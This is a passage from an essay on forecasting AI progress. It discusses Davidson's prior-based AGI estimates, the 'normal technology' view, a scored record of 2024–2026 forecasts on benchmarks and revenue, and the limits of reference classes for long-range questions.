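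| An increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combines these versions by weighting them. He chooses the initial weights by intuition, then lowers the weight of any version that had given AGI a high chance of arriving by now. Suppose two versions start with equal weight, and one gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2020 while the other gave 1%. Since AGI had not arrived, the weight of the first falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.99), or 17%. His final estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8%, and other plausible inputs give estimates from 1% to 18%.

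His cautious spending scenario, in which the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, already looks far too low. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) lists training runs above that price by 2023 among the predictions that came true. With only the higher scenario of $100 billion, the central figure for computing power rises from 15% to 20%.

A reader of the explainer *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that the idea of a "first trial" at inventing AGI makes no sense. Davidson answers that the trials don't have to be real, because they are only a way to spread probability over how long the work might take. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps instead, the yearly probabilities came within a factor of two of those from his trial-based model after a few decades.

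A bigger limitation, which he acknowledges, is that the method does not account for how close researchers are to succeeding. Rerunning the calendar-year version at the end of 2026, assuming AGI has not arrived, gives 70 failures with ten years left. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. The estimate fell during six years of rapid progress because the only new input was that AGI had not yet arrived.

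### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with technologies such as electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and expect AI's effects to spread over decades. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the opposing view that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent, and transform the world very shortly afterwards.

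Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on a reference class as much as Hanson's does, but they also give a causal argument for theirs. Businesses have to reorganise before a new technology makes them much more productive, and a better invention doesn't remove that delay. The argument is weaker if AI can do much of the reorganising itself, which electric motors could not. Their forecast doesn't conflict with Davidson's, because someone could think that AGI is likely by 2036 and still expect it to take decades to change most workplaces.

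In an earlier essay, they argued that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy, partly because nothing comparable has ever happened. This is consistent with their later essay, since there are many past technologies to learn from but no past human extinctions. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with them about the risk but sympathises with their caution, because scientific norms rightly exclude some evidence that an individual would use.

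"AI as Normal Technology", as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The summer 2026 contest that Wilson reports ended in a near tie between professionals and the best bots. This fits the prediction so far, but the result would be the same if AI had just reached the human level and were about to surpass it.

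### How forecasts of AI have done

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
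| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | The scenario *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

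Todd had been more optimistic than most about both tests. He did better at forecasting the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April, and Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track. In the wider economy, neither growth nor employment had changed much by October, as Todd and most other forecasters had predicted.

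The result depends on which forecasts one counts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks famous public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only one had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Anyone correcting a new forecast for past errors must therefore decide whether it belongs with panels' numerical forecasts, which were mostly too low, or with bold claims in the press, which were mostly too early.

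### Base rates or the wrong classes

Todd's account of his own errors suggests that his choice of past data was a large part of the problem. AI began to improve faster in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, and he often forecast something halfway between it and the old one. The same choice of time window moved the North Korean forecast from 13% to 39%. He also underestimated how quickly scores would rise on a steady trend, since a score that goes from 2% to 4% in one period can go from 10% to 20% in a later one.

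The more accurate forecasts also relied on past data. Nardo credits successful forecasters of AI capabilities with taking trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) based its scenario of superhuman AI on trend extrapolation, along with war games and expert feedback. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described, which would make it one of the most accurate forecasts. The record is therefore stronger evidence against reference classes that imply slow progress than against the use of past cases.

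Yudkowsky worried that supporters of the outside view would wait to see which forecast did best and then find a reference class that could have produced it. A forecast's success is evidence for using recent AI trends as a reference class only if the forecaster chose them beforehand, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did. Their success still doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from the trends rather than from the war games or their knowledge of the field.

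The misses are also less independent than they look. A single acceleration in AI raised the test scores, the revenue and the number of solved problems. If there was a 30% chance in early 2025 that the faster trend would last, a sensible forecaster could have guessed too low on nearly everything through bad luck. Alexander reports that some experts see no problem with forecasts of AI progress. That view is harder to believe if forecasters make the same error year after year, as he describes.

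Causal models have also produced forecasts that now look wrong. Cotra's *Bio Anchors* model estimated the computing power AGI would need from comparisons with the brain and evolution. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, most of the model's disputed assumptions held up, but its central forecast of AGI in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

Success with trend lines also does not carry over to every question about AI. Nardo reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Kokotajlo, and found that most of the technical predictions had come true but most of the political and cultural ones had not. Trends can also break, as they did in the epidemics where more capable models overestimated future cases. A forecaster who switches to the fastest recent trend for every question could repeat Todd's mistake in the other direction.

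### From short questions to long ones

AI forecasters seem to share the human tendency to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems.

AI forecasting systems also give low probabilities to major agreements on AI. Alexander asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and was dismayed, but decided that the question was unlike those on which the systems had been shown to forecast well. That is a fair reason to doubt the forecasts, though he admits that he rejected them the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

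Assumptions about AI can also affect long-range forecasts on other subjects. When FutureSearch put the chance of halving respiratory infections by 2040 at 7%, it described this in its summary as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose the chance of halving infections is 5% without that acceleration and 50% with it. A forecast of 7% then implies only about a 4% chance of the acceleration. Someone who put the chance of acceleration at 50% would forecast about 28%, even if they agreed with FutureSearch about the medicine.

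*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. One reason is that some errors that matter greatly over decades barely affect scores on short-term questions. Suppose an AI milestone has a 3% chance of happening each year, but a forecaster uses a reference class that implies 1%. On a three-month question, they would say 0.25% instead of 0.76%, which adds about 0.00003 to their expected Brier score. On a 30-year question, they would say 26% instead of 60%, which adds 0.11. This forecaster could still rank among the best on a benchmark of three-month questions.

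Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute was studying how far forecasting skill carries over to other kinds of question. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters, and they expected better measurements within a few months.

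Causal questions are harder still, because an outcome can share a cause with the event that came before it. A party may win because the economy is already weak, so a weak economy after its victory doesn't show that the victory caused it. An AI forecaster could try to separate the victory's effect from other causes by estimating the result for every combination of other factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to estimate but would take a machine little compute.

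The institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test forecasters because real events such as elections can't be rerun. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect, which gives them long-range outcomes in hours instead of decades. But the rules stay the same from one game to the next, so past games remain a good reference class for new ones. The test therefore can't show whether a forecaster would notice when a new technology had made its usual reference class a poor guide.
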